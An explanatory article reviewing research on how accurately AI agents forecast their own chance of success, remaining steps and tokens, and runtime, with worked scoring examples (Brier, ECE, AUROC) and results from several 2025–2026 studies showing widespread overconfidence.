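# How well AI agents forecast their own remaining work and chance of success

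## What does it mean for an agent to forecast its own work?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task through repeated actions, such as running commands or editing files, rather than answering once. A self-forecast is the agent's own estimate of how likely it is to succeed, how much work remains, and how long that work will take. Most experiments on self-forecasts date from 2025 and 2026, and most use programming tasks because automatic tests can check whether a fix works.

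One such task is fixing a bug in Astropy, an open-source Python library for astronomy. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) traced an agent's attempt to fix it. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. It used its first round to plan. In round 10 it read a test file and wrote a script to reproduce the bug, in round 17 it wrote a debugging script, and in round 23 it ran tests. After more tests and tidying up in round 28, it finished in round 31 with a summary of the fix.

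Anyone who hands over a job like this wants to know whether the agent will manage it, how much work is left and how long it will take. At the end of round 10, the agent had 21 more rounds to go, but that number could be known only once the work was over. The agent would have had to base a forecast at that point on a bug report, some source code and a script it had just written.

### The parts of a run

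A language model by itself only reads and writes text. The software around it, the harness, gives it tools, keeps its history and determines when an attempt ends. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a benchmark on how agents handle time, uses "agent" to mean the model inside its harness, and that seems the right unit for forecasting. A model with a perfect sense of its own skill could still misjudge an attempt if the harness cut it off early or left out a tool. Anthropic reports from its own engineering work that harness design substantially affects how well agents do in long coding sessions.

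A run is one complete attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final answer or cutoff. A step is one round in which the model produces output and, usually, a tool returns a result, so the Astropy run had 31 steps. Success depends on the state of things when the run ends, regardless of what the agent claims. In its engineering notes on evaluation, Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight. The run succeeds only if the reservation is in the database. For a coding task, success normally means that the repaired program passes the benchmark's tests.

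Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, often a word or a piece of one, and providers bill by them. The harness in the Astropy run fed the whole history back to the model at every step, so the model read the same text many times. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, step 31 reads about 31,000 tokens, and the whole run reads 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 31) = 496,000 tokens, though only 31,000 of them are new. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the total. Providers reduce the bill through caching, which means storing the work already done on a piece of text and charging much less when the same text is sent again. Bai and colleagues found that re-reading was still the largest expense in every phase of the agent's work, even at this lower price.

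### Four quantities

The success forecast is the probability that the agent gives to solving the task. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, define it conditionally, which in plain words comes to this:

success forecast = P(the agent succeeds on the task | the information it has at that moment)

The forecast depends on the information after the bar, which grows during the run. At the start, it may be a bug report and a folder of source code. Later it includes everything the agent has tried, and at the end it includes a finished repair. Forecasts of 60% at the start and 20% an hour later can therefore both be reasonable for the same run.

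A feasibility forecast is a yes-or-no judgment on whether the agent can still finish within its budget. An agent that would probably succeed with unlimited steps might still warrant a "no" with three steps left. In *BAGEN*, a study of whether agents can keep track of their budgets, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a limit of 2,500 tokens for a box-pushing puzzle and 160 turns for a coding task. At each turn, they asked the agent either to declare the task impossible or to give a range for how many more tokens or turns it needed. They counted any range as a "yes".

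That range is a forecast of remaining work. If C_k is what the run has spent by step k and C_T is the total when it ends, the true remaining amount is

R_k = C_T − C_k

If we count steps in the Astropy run, R_10 = 31 − 10 = 21. A token count depends on which tokens are included. Lin and colleagues count only the new tokens in each turn, while Bai and colleagues also count the text that the model rereads. In the made-up run above, those two conventions give 31,000 and 496,000 tokens, a sixteenfold difference that involves no forecasting error. The budget may also cover resources other than the model's own steps and tokens. Lin and colleagues built a warehouse simulation in which the agent's orders use up money, weeks and storage space, and the agent has to estimate all three.

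Wall-clock time, the time that passes for the person waiting, depends on more than the task and the token count. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-center chip, 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card, or 8 seconds over a network connection. A model's training data includes a lot about how long programming takes people, and the harness can show it a clock, but its input doesn't include how fast it is running. An agent could therefore predict its token count exactly and still get the minutes wrong. The question also has to specify whose time it means, so Garikaparthi's prompt stresses the word "you".

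### Before, during and after

Before the run, the agent can base its forecast only on the task and its environment. Experimenters have to make sure it does not solve the problem before forecasting. Kaddour and colleagues let their forecasting agent read the code but not run or change anything. A reasoning model can finish a short programming exercise in its hidden reasoning before it states a probability, so in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) set the limit on that reasoning to zero.

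An agent can revise its forecast during a run. Barkan and colleagues, in their experiment with longer tasks, asked for a new probability after every tool call, up to a maximum of 70 calls. Kaddour and colleagues asked at 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. That schedule works only on recorded runs, because a user cannot locate the halfway point of a live run without knowing how long it will be.

Once a run ends, the agent has no remaining steps to predict, and a question about duration tests whether it can reconstruct how long the run took. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ask "How long did it take you to complete this task?" and compare the reply with a timer the agent can't access. If an agent that has just handed in its repair gives a probability of success, that is still a forecast, because the outcome is unknown until the grader runs.

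Studies also differ in which agent makes the forecast, and when. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) has the agent write a confidence figure next to each action, so the forecast and the work come from the same run. Lin and colleagues avoid this because producing the estimate uses tokens, which would be mixed up with the tokens the task needs. They record a complete run without any budget limit, then show the model each stretch of the recording and ask what it expects from there. Kaddour and colleagues use a separate agent, built on the same underlying model, to make the judgment. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko collect the advance forecast in one session and time the task in another. In that design, "self" means the same kind of agent rather than the same attempt, and some of the measured error will come from ordinary variation between runs, which no forecaster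 could remove.

### The question before agents

The idea is older than coding agents. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model can predict which questions it will answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each of a large set of trivia questions and trained the model to predict the share that would be correct, which they called P(IK), for "I know". A question with 20 correct answers should get about 67%. On new trivia questions, the largest models' predictions matched the results well. On arithmetic, code and story completion, the predictions still helped separate the questions the model could answer from those it could not, to varying degrees, but the percentages were often inaccurate.

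Kadavath and colleagues also had models judge their own answers after writing them. Asking a model before and after it does the work therefore dates back to 2022. Asking during the work came later, since a trivia answer has no intermediate stage at which to ask. Kaddour and colleagues present their success forecast as an extension of P(IK) from answering questions to taking actions.

### Scoring a probability

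A single forecast of 70% is hard to fault because it is consistent with both success and failure, so scoring requires many tasks. Let N be the number of tasks, p_i the forecast probability of success on task i, and y_i the outcome (1 if the agent solved the task, 0 if not).

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of all the tasks on which the agent says 70%, it should solve about 70%. The crudest check compares averages. Overconfidence, as Barkan and colleagues compute it, is the average forecast minus the actual success rate:

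overconfidence = (1/N) Σ p_i − (1/N) Σ y_i

An average can hide errors that cancel. An agent that is much too sure on hard tasks and much too timid on easy ones may come out at zero. Expected calibration error (ECE) guards against this by sorting the forecasts into bins and comparing forecast with outcome inside each bin. If bin b holds n_b tasks, with average forecast p̄_b and success rate ȳ_b, then

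ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |p̄_b − ȳ_b|

A score of zero is perfect. The score depends on the choice of bins. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of forecasts, while Hathidara uses ten bins of equal width. With few tasks, this choice can affect the score more than anything else does, as the example below shows.

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between forecast and outcome:

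Brier = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25. Its main attraction is that a forecaster cannot improve its expected score by shading the number up or down. Suppose the true chance of success is q and the agent states p. With probability q the penalty is (1 − p)², and with probability 1 − q it is p², so the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

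The term q(1 − q) measures how unpredictable the task is and does not depend on the forecast. The term (p − q)² measures the forecaster's error and is zero only when p = q.

Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to successes than to failures. The usual measure is AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Its definition through the curve is not very illuminating, but an equivalent one is easy to state. Pick one solved task and one failed task at random; AUROC is the probability that the solved one has the higher forecast, with ties counting half:

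AUROC = P(p_solved > p_failed) + ½ P(p_solved = p_failed)

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving every probability leaves it unchanged.

### Ten tasks, three forecasters

Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks and solves four, so its base rate (the share of tasks it solves) is 40%. Forecaster A predicts an 80% chance of success on every task, and Forecaster B predicts 40% on every task. Forecaster C predicts 90% on the four tasks the agent goes on to solve and 70% on the six it fails. ECE is calculated here with equal forecasts in the same bin.

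| Forecaster | Success forecasts | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all ten | 40 points | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| B | 40% on all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| C | 90% on the four solved, 70% on the six failed | 38 points | 0.46 | 0.298 | 1 |
| C, less 38 points | 52% on the four solved, 32% on the six failed | 0 | 0.38 | 0.154 | 1 |

For A, each solved task has a penalty of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each failure has a penalty of (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, so the Brier score is (4 × 0.04 + 6 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.40. For B, the penalties are 0.36 and 0.16, so the score is (4 × 0.36 + 6 × 0.16) / 10 = 0.24. For C, they are 0.01 and 0.49, so the score is (4 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.298.

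AUROC compares each success with each failure, so four successes and six failures make 24 pairs. A and B each give the same number to both tasks in every pair, so all 24 are ties and their AUROC is 0.5. C gives the solved task a higher number in all 24, so its AUROC is 1. If C had forecast 95% for one of the failures, that task would have ranked above all four successes, and C's AUROC would have dropped to 20/24, or about 0.83.

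Calibration and discrimination are separate properties, and a forecaster can have either one without the other. B is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts are of no use for choosing among the tasks. Someone who used them to decide which four of the ten to leave to the agent and which six to give to a person would do no better than picking at random. C's forecasts would sort the tasks without a mistake, but C is 38 points overconfident, and its Brier score is worse than B's and worse than the score for forecasting 50% on every task.

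The Brier decomposition splits each score into loss from unpredictable outcomes and loss from miscalibrated forecasts. A's 0.40 consists of 0.24 for the unpredictability of a task with a 40% chance of success and (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.16 for overstating that chance. B doesn't overstate the chance, so its score is just the 0.24. C's forecasts separate the tasks that always succeed from those that always fail, so its whole 0.298 comes from giving the two groups the wrong percentages.

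Wrong percentages are easier to fix than a failure to rank tasks. Subtracting 38 points from each of C's forecasts removes the overconfidence, preserves the ranking, and lowers the Brier score to 0.154, well below B's. Subtracting 40 points from each of A's forecasts only turns A into B. B gives every task the same forecast, so adding a constant can't rank one task above another.

A constant shift does not make C perfectly calibrated. After the correction, C forecasts 52% for tasks that the agent always solves and 32% for tasks that it never solves, so the ECE remains at 0.38. A full correction would also spread the forecasts apart. Platt scaling, a common method, does this by fitting an S-shaped curve from stated probabilities to past outcomes. When Kaddour and colleagues applied it to one model's judgments of finished repairs, the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. Rescaling cannot have improved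 the raw forecasts' AUROC of 0.58, because a rising curve keeps the forecasts in the same order. The corrected agent closely resembled B. Such a correction also needs a record of past runs, and it may fail on new kinds of task, much as the predictions that Kadavath and colleagues trained on trivia lost their calibration on other tasks.

The example also shows that, with few tasks, ECE can depend heavily on how the forecasts are binned. If B's ten forecasts are split into ten equally filled bins, each bin holds one forecast and has a success rate of either 0 or 1. B's ECE then rises from 0 to 0.48, although the forecasts are the same.

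When an agent forecasts at every step, its AUROC depends on which pairs of steps are compared. Hathidara points out that a step may rightly get high confidence because the task is easy, because this attempt is going well, or because the run is near its end. An AUROC over all steps mixes these reasons together. To isolate the agent's sense of how the present attempt is going, he compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and, in the strictest version, only at the same step number. An agent that knows only which tasks are hard would score well on the mixed measure but at chance on the strictest one. Knowing that a task is hard may be enough to decide whether to start it, but deciding whether to stop a particular run halfway also requires a sense of how that run is going.

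### Scoring ranges, verdicts and durations

Remaining steps and tokens are amounts, so the agent can give a range. Coverage is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside it:

coverage = (1/M) Σ 1[L_j ≤ R_j ≤ U_j]

Here M is the number of forecasts, L_j and U_j are the ends of the range in forecast j, R_j is the true remaining amount, and the bracket counts 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. Coverage alone is easy to game. "Between one step and a million" is always right. Lin and colleagues therefore multiply the 0 or 1 for each forecast by a measure of tightness:

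tightness = max(0, 1 − (U − L) / R)

At step 10, the Astropy run has 21 steps left. A range of 15 to 25 contains the true value and has a tightness of 1 − 10/21, so it scores about 0.52. A range of 5 to 60 also contains it but scores 0, because its width of 55 steps is greater than the 21 steps left. A range of 8 to 12 is narrower but misses the true value, so it also scores 0. Lin and colleagues apply this score only to successful runs, and an answer of "impossible" on those runs scores 0.

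Yes-or-no feasibility forecasts are scored with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of "impossible" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of cases bound to fail that receive that verdict.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose six of ten tasks are beyond the budget, and the agent declares three impossible and is right about two. Its precision is 2/3, its recall is 2/6, and its F1 is 0.44. Its accuracy is 50%, but accuracy can be misleadingly high for an agent that never gives up. If nine tasks in ten are feasible, an agent that always answers "yes" is 90% accurate, but it detects no failures, so its F1 for failures is 0.

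Durations call for ratios. Ten minutes of error is serious on a five-minute task and trivial on an eight-hour one. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measure how many times too high or too low each forecast f_i is against the true runtime t_i, and take the geometric mean, which averages by multiplying the values and taking the N-th root:

deviation factor = (Π max(f_i / t_i, t_i / f_i))^(1/N)

The deviation factor is 1 for an exact forecast. For a ten-minute run, it is 2 whether the agent forecasts 20 minutes or 5. It therefore measures the size of the error but not its direction, so readers also need the ratio f/t to see whether the agent forecasts too high or too low.

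Runtime forecasts can also have the right scale without ranking the tasks by length. Suppose three tasks take 5, 15 and 45 minutes, and one forecaster says 15 minutes for each. The ratios of forecast to runtime are 3, 1 and 1/3, so their median and geometric mean are both 1, and the forecaster looks unbiased. The deviation factor is the cube root of 9, about 2.1. Another forecaster says 15, 45 and 135 minutes. Its deviation factor is 3, which is worse, but dividing its forecasts by three would make them all correct. Rescaling can't do this for the first forecaster, whose forecasts don't distinguish short tasks from long ones.

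To tell such cases apart, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fit the line log f = α + β log t, where f is the forecast and t is the true runtime. The slope β is 1 when forecasts grow in proportion to true runtimes and 0 when they don't vary with them. The threefold overestimate therefore has a slope of 1, and the constant answer has a slope of 0. Bai and colleagues use the correlation between predicted and actual tokens for a similar purpose. A correlation of 1 means that the two lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Garikaparthi reports a correlation together with the median ratio of estimated to actual time. The median ratio alone is not enough, because the forecaster who always says 15 minutes would get a ratio of 1.

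## Can an agent tell in advance whether it will succeed?

The most direct test is to show a model a task, ask it to estimate its chance of success, and then have it try. Barkan and colleagues did this with BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 short Python programming problems. The model answers each one with a single piece of code, so it isn't yet working as an agent, but this is still a good place to start because nothing that happens during the work can influence the forecast.

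The models were from Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude families. The newest were GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025. The prompt contained an instruction not to solve the problem, a warning that failing it later would be very costly, and a request for the chance of success as a percentage. Separately, the model wrote the code and the benchmark's tests checked it.

Every model overestimated its success rate, though most ranked the tasks better than chance. Barkan and colleagues plot each model's overconfidence and AUROC (how well it ranked the tasks) without listing the values, so the clearest results are the trends within families. Among the Claude models, overconfidence fell with each step up in average score on four capability benchmarks, and AUROC tended to rise. The Llama and GPT models showed no such trend, but several of them still ranked the tasks better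 than most Claude models.

The rise in AUROC is better evidence of self-knowledge than the fall in overconfidence. If every model in a family forecast 90% on every task, overconfidence would fall as newer models solved more tasks, but AUROC would not change. The capability ranking also depended partly on success at the experiment's own tasks, because BigCodeBench was one of the four benchmarks used to rank the models. But the AUROC trend is based on only a handful of models from one company.

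The newer models ran with hidden reasoning turned off, a setting people would seldom choose for hard programming. Reasoning about which parts of a task look difficult might improve a forecast without solving the task. However, in Barkan and colleagues' experiment with longer tasks, the models that could reason forecast no better than the rest.

### Nine contracts

In the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues had the model play a software contractor and offered it nine contracts in sequence, each for a BigCodeBench task. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. An accepted contract paid $1 if the code passed all the tests and cost $1 if it didn't. The model then learned the result and its total profit so far, and the whole history stayed in the conversation. If it declined, it never found out whether it could have done the job. Its instructions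 were to decline contracts it wasn't confident about and to treat earlier failures as a sign of overconfidence.

To control the chance of success, Barkan and colleagues used 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. Each position in a sequence of nine could hold a solvable or an unsolvable task, giving 2⁹ = 512 patterns. They ran each pattern once, with tasks chosen at random and none repeated within a sequence. For GPT 5.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, they replaced the tasks on which the new model's result didn't match the pattern.

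The 512 trials cover every pattern of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so exactly half of them have a solvable task at any given position, regardless of what came before. A model that has just failed four times in a row still has an even chance of getting a task it can do. It can learn from its history that half the contracts are beyond it, but not whether the next one will be.

Let h be the share of solvable tasks that the model accepts, and f the share of unsolvable tasks that it accepts. Then

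expected profit per contract = ½ × h × $1 − ½ × f × $1 = $(h − f)/2

Accepting everything makes h and f both 1, so the wins and losses cancel and the profit is zero. Declining everything or tossing a coin also earns zero. A perfect forecaster accepts every solvable task and no others. It earns $1 on half the contracts, an average of $0.50 per contract, or $4.50 over all nine.

GPT 4.1's profit stayed near zero. Its forecasts hardly changed as its failures added up, and it kept accepting nearly as many contracts as before. Claude Sonnet 3.5 also kept overestimating its chance of success, but by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profit rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT 4.5 also earned much more by the end. Claude Opus 4, a larger model than the Sonnets, did worse than any of them.

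Better ranking explains little of these gains. Over the nine contracts, Sonnet 3.5's AUROC didn't improve, most other models' improved only slightly, and several of the smaller models' got worse. Profit can rise even when ranking doesn't improve. Suppose a model accepts 95% of the solvable tasks and 90% of the unsolvable ones, which earns it 2.5 cents per contract. If it then becomes choosier and accepts 70% of the solvable tasks and 40% of the unsolvable ones, it earns 15 cents. Both pairs of figures fit the same ranking, with an AUROC of about 0.65. The model could already tell the tasks apart to some extent, but it barely used that ability while it was accepting nearly everything.

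Even at the ninth contract, every model's average forecast was above 50%, although a model could have removed its overconfidence by answering "50%" every time.

The choice of tasks probably made the ranking easier than it would be in ordinary work. Barkan and colleagues left out the 676 tasks that some models solved and others failed. A model can sort the remaining tasks by estimating how hard each Python problem is for language models in general, without accounting for its own particular strengths.

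### Good decisions from bad forecasts

If a contract earns $1 for success and loses $1 for failure, a model that believes it has an 80% chance of success expects to make 0.8 × $1 − 0.2 × $1 = $0.60, so it should accept. If its true chance is 50%, the contract is worth nothing on average. The model's mistake is then overestimating its chance of success, not deciding to accept, and Barkan and colleagues argue that this is what they observed.

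Their argument has two parts. First, they grouped the decisions by how much money the model had at the time, from −$8 to $8, and found the forecast cutoff in each group that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. A consistent decision-maker accepts when its forecast is above the cutoff and declines when it is below. Nearly all the decisions fitted this rule.

Then they worked out how much each model must value money to have those cutoffs. At the cutoff p, a model with w dollars should be indifferent between accepting and declining, so its utility function u must satisfy

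p × u(w + 1) + (1 − p) × u(w − 1) = u(w)

This rearranges to

u(w + 1) − u(w) = ((1 − p)/p) × (u(w) − u(w − 1))

With a cutoff of 60%, for instance, a dollar gained is worth two-thirds as much as a dollar lost. By this formula, every model was risk-averse, meaning that its cutoff was above 50%. Risk aversion helps explain why Sonnet 3.5 declined so many more contracts after only a modest fall in its forecasts. A model with a cutoff of 75% accepts a contract when its forecast is 80% and declines when it is 70%, though both forecasts may be far too high.

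Barkan and colleagues count the fact that utility always rises with money as further evidence of rationality. It adds very little, because (1 − p)/p in the formula above is positive for any cutoff between 0 and 1, so each extra dollar must have a positive value. The consistent cutoffs are better evidence, but the reply format could also explain them. The probability came first and the decision straight after it, so a model could easily fit its decision to the number it had just written. The apparent caution may also come from the instruction to decline doubtful contracts. The experiment does show that the decisions were consistent with the stated forecasts, so a model with more accurate forecasts would probably have chosen better contracts.

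*Do frontier LLMs know what they know* describes the Delegate Game, which tests whether a model knows its limits without asking it for probabilities. The model can answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate whose ability it has seen. The researchers had already tested the model on the same questions, so they could check whether it kept the ones it had got right. The correlation between keeping a question and having answered it correctly was at most 0.32, and part of that may come from surface cues such as question length. Models' choices therefore reflect some knowledge of their limits, as their stated probabilities do, but that knowledge is weak.

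### How people compare

Barkan and colleagues had no human baseline. Paying programmers to forecast and then attempt long coding tasks would have been expensive. The best comparison comes from quite different tasks. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with chatbots in five studies, two of which asked for predictions of outside events. On American football games, people picked the winner 61% of the time and estimated that they had done so 59% of the time. ChatGPT was right 66% of the time and estimated 67%, while Google's Bard was right 57% of the time and estimated 66%. On the Academy Awards, people expected to get 4.3 of nine categories right and got 3.7. Google's Gemini predicted 6.1 and got 6.1.

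The other three studies are closer to this section's question because they collected a forecast before the main round and an estimate after it. One used a drawing game, and two used quizzes with two possible answers per question. The second quiz was about life at an unnamed university. The table shows the average number of correct answers.

| | Trivia (22 questions): forecast | Correct | Estimate afterwards | University quiz (30 questions): forecast | Correct | Estimate afterwards |
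|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 | 18.0 | 15.5 | 16.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 | 22.7 | 16.3 | 22.9 |
| Gemini Flash (1.5, then 2.0) | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 | 17.8 | 16.7 | 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet (3.5, then 3.7) | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 | 18.9 | 19.3 | 20.3 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 18.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |

Claude Sonnet's forecasts were too low on both quizzes, so overconfidence isn't universal in language models. The other models' forecasts were too high on both. People's forecasts were about right on the trivia quiz and too high on the university quiz.

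Nobody told the players how they had done in the main round, so any improvement in their estimates afterwards had to come from the experience of answering. In the drawing game, people expected to recognize 13.1 of 20 sketches, recognized 12.4, and afterwards estimated 12.9. ChatGPT forecast 13.2 and recognized 12.5, but afterwards estimated 16.1. Gemini forecast 10.0, recognized fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated 14.4.

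The results are more mixed than the university's announcement of the research suggests. In that announcement, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel reported that only the people appeared able to adjust their expectations. But Haiku's estimates came closer to its scores in both quizzes, and Sonnet's did in one. On the trivia, people went from roughly right to badly underconfident, with an average estimate below the 11 correct answers expected from guessing.

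Across all five studies, Cash and colleagues made 24 comparisons of how far people and models misjudged their total scores. The models were more accurate in 13, about equal in four and less accurate in seven. In 28 comparisons of the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, the models did better in ten, about as well in 14 and worse in four. This second set uses confidence ratings given after each answer, so it doesn't measure forecasting in advance. People also had little chance to show this ability on the quizzes, because they scored barely above guessing and no one can reliably tell which of their own guesses are correct. In the drawing game, where people knew many of the answers, their AUROC was 0.79 and ChatGPT's was 0.76.

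So models seem to be roughly as good as ordinary people at judging their own performance on games like these. It is still unknown whether they match an experienced programmer at estimating the chance of fixing a particular bug. Models and people may also make different kinds of errors. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* that people tend to be underconfident on easy tasks and overconfident on hard ones. The confidence of the three models they tested on question-answering tasks changed less with difficulty. If a model's confidence stays high as tasks get harder, its forecasts will be most wrong on the hardest tasks, where a warning would be most useful.

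### Do more capable models forecast better?

Barkan and colleagues found that more capable models forecast better in only one of their three model families. But in the Delegate Game, larger and more recent models generally did better. Claude models again did well for their size and Gemini models did poorly, while GPT-4.1 did worse than the older GPT-4o. These differences suggest that how a company trains its models matters as well as their general ability. Deliberate training can help, and Hathidara used it to raise an agent's AUROC at the first step from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70.

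All of those comparisons use models from 2025 or earlier. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have repeated either of Barkan and colleagues' experiments with models released in 2026. The closest is *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026), which asked models to forecast their success on real agent tasks. These involved configuring systems, repairing code or processing data by typing commands in a terminal. Each model made five separate forecasts from the task description alone, then attempted the task up to 32 times. Averaging so many attempts gives a much better estimate of the true chance of success than a single pass or fail.

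They compared GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from China, with two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, which is Qwen3.5-9B after further training on terminal tasks. The table shows the results on a benchmark of 100 tasks. Each average forecast is the success rate plus the overconfidence, and the last column gives the Brier score from forecasting the model's base rate on every task.

| | Success rate | Average forecast | Overconfidence | Brier score | Brier score of the base rate |
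|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 points | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 points | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 points | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The stronger models were less overconfident, mostly because they solved more tasks. Tmax was 16 points less overconfident than Qwen. About 13 of those points came from its higher success rate and only about 3 from a lower forecast. On a harder benchmark of 89 tasks, all three models lowered their forecasts, but not quite enough, so their overconfidence grew to 15, 24 and 41 points.

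None of the three models forecast better than its own base rate would have. Removing the average overconfidence from the forecasts would bring the Brier scores to about 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26, still about the same as the base rate's. Either the forecasts contained little information about which tasks the model would solve, or the models expressed that information on the wrong scale. An AUROC would help distinguish these explanations, but Suvarna and colleagues don't report one. On one of their tasks, GLM-5.2 and Qwen both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen never solved it.

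The closest evidence for closed models from 2026 comes from question answering rather than agent tasks. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, before they answered each question, how likely they were to get it right. GPT-5.4's AUROC was 0.57 on factual questions, 0.68 on logic and 0.72 on mathematics. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.66 on factual questions and 0.77 on logic, but only 0.50 on mathematics, which is no better than chance. Neither model was better in all three subjects, and a user couldn't have predicted either model's score in one subject from its score in another.

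Forecasting errors are larger on much harder problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. The model then worked on them for about three weeks, using web search, computation and parallel copies of itself. It settled nine of the 87 problems that turned out to be clearly stated and still open. This is a remarkable mathematical result, but the model was badly overconfident, with an average forecast of 62% and a success rate of 10%.

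Some of that 51-point gap comes from how the list was made. If a model's forecasts err in both directions, a list of problems with high forecasts will include many where the forecast was too high. Barkan and colleagues avoided this by asking about every task in a fixed set. Good calibration on one kind of task also doesn't guarantee good calibration on another. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that when the closely related GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether portraits were real or AI-generated, its average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. But it was rating judgments it had already made, which is easier than forecasting weeks of research.

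The conjecture forecasts had some value as a ranking. Their AUROC was 0.71, but with only nine successes the margin of error is about 0.2 either way, and some of the solved problems shared a single argument. The model gave 17 problems a probability of 75% or more and solved four of them. A random 17 from the list would have included about two of the solved problems.

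## Does the forecast get better as the agent works and after it finishes?

An agent partway through a repair should forecast better than one that has only seen the bug report, because it has read the relevant code, tried a fix and perhaps seen a test fail. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long changes to real software projects. The average solution changes 107 lines across about four files, and a run takes up to about 15 minutes.

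OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and a second instance of each model made the forecasts for that model's runs. Before the run, the forecaster had the task description and could look through the project's files and version history. During the run, it read a record of the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps. After the run, it had the task description and the patch (the working agent's changes to the code) and could look through the patched project. It could never run code, so it couldn't find out the result by testing.

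### Before the run and after it

The table gives the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets for GPT and Claude. The last row gives the Brier score a forecaster would get by predicting the model's base rate on every task.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average forecast before the run | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average forecast from the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
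| AUROC before the run | 0.62 (0.50 to 0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49 to 0.78) |
| AUROC from the finished patch | 0.58 (0.46 to 0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42 to 0.67) |
| Brier score before the run | 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
| Brier score from the finished patch | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
| Brier score of the base rate | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.20 |

Every forecast was far too high. The finished patch didn't help any of the three models rank the tasks, and each model's AUROC was slightly lower after the run than before it.

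That is too little evidence to conclude that seeing the patch makes the forecast worse. The intervals overlap almost entirely, and none of the differences is statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues call the pattern suggestive because the difference is in the same direction for all three models. But three independent differences would all be in that direction by chance one time in eight, and these aren't even independent, because the models worked on the same 100 tasks.

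The intervals do rule out a large benefit from seeing the complete patch. With the patch, a reviewer's AUROC is at most about 0.70 for GPT and 0.67 for Claude. Even at those values, a model would not reliably recognize its own bad repairs by reading them.

Gemini's forecasts before the run averaged 99%, which left almost no room to distinguish one task from another. After the run, most of its forecasts were still near 100%. Its low AUROC may therefore reflect a tendency to forecast near-certain success as much as a lack of information about the tasks.

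Kaddour and colleagues also count how often the forecasts were badly wrong in each direction. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the forecasts for solved tasks were below 30%. This difference mostly reflects how high the forecasts were on average. A forecaster that answered 75% on every task would produce an even larger difference, 100% against 0%.

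### How a plausible patch can mislead

Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a complete patch helps so little because it anchors the reviewer on whether the code looks right, at the expense of thinking about how hard the task is. In their example, the task was to make qutebrowser, an open-source web browser, support a new dark-mode setting in its underlying engine. Before the run, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success and identified the biggest risk, which was that the agent would need the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software the engine builds on, and had no reference to look it up in.

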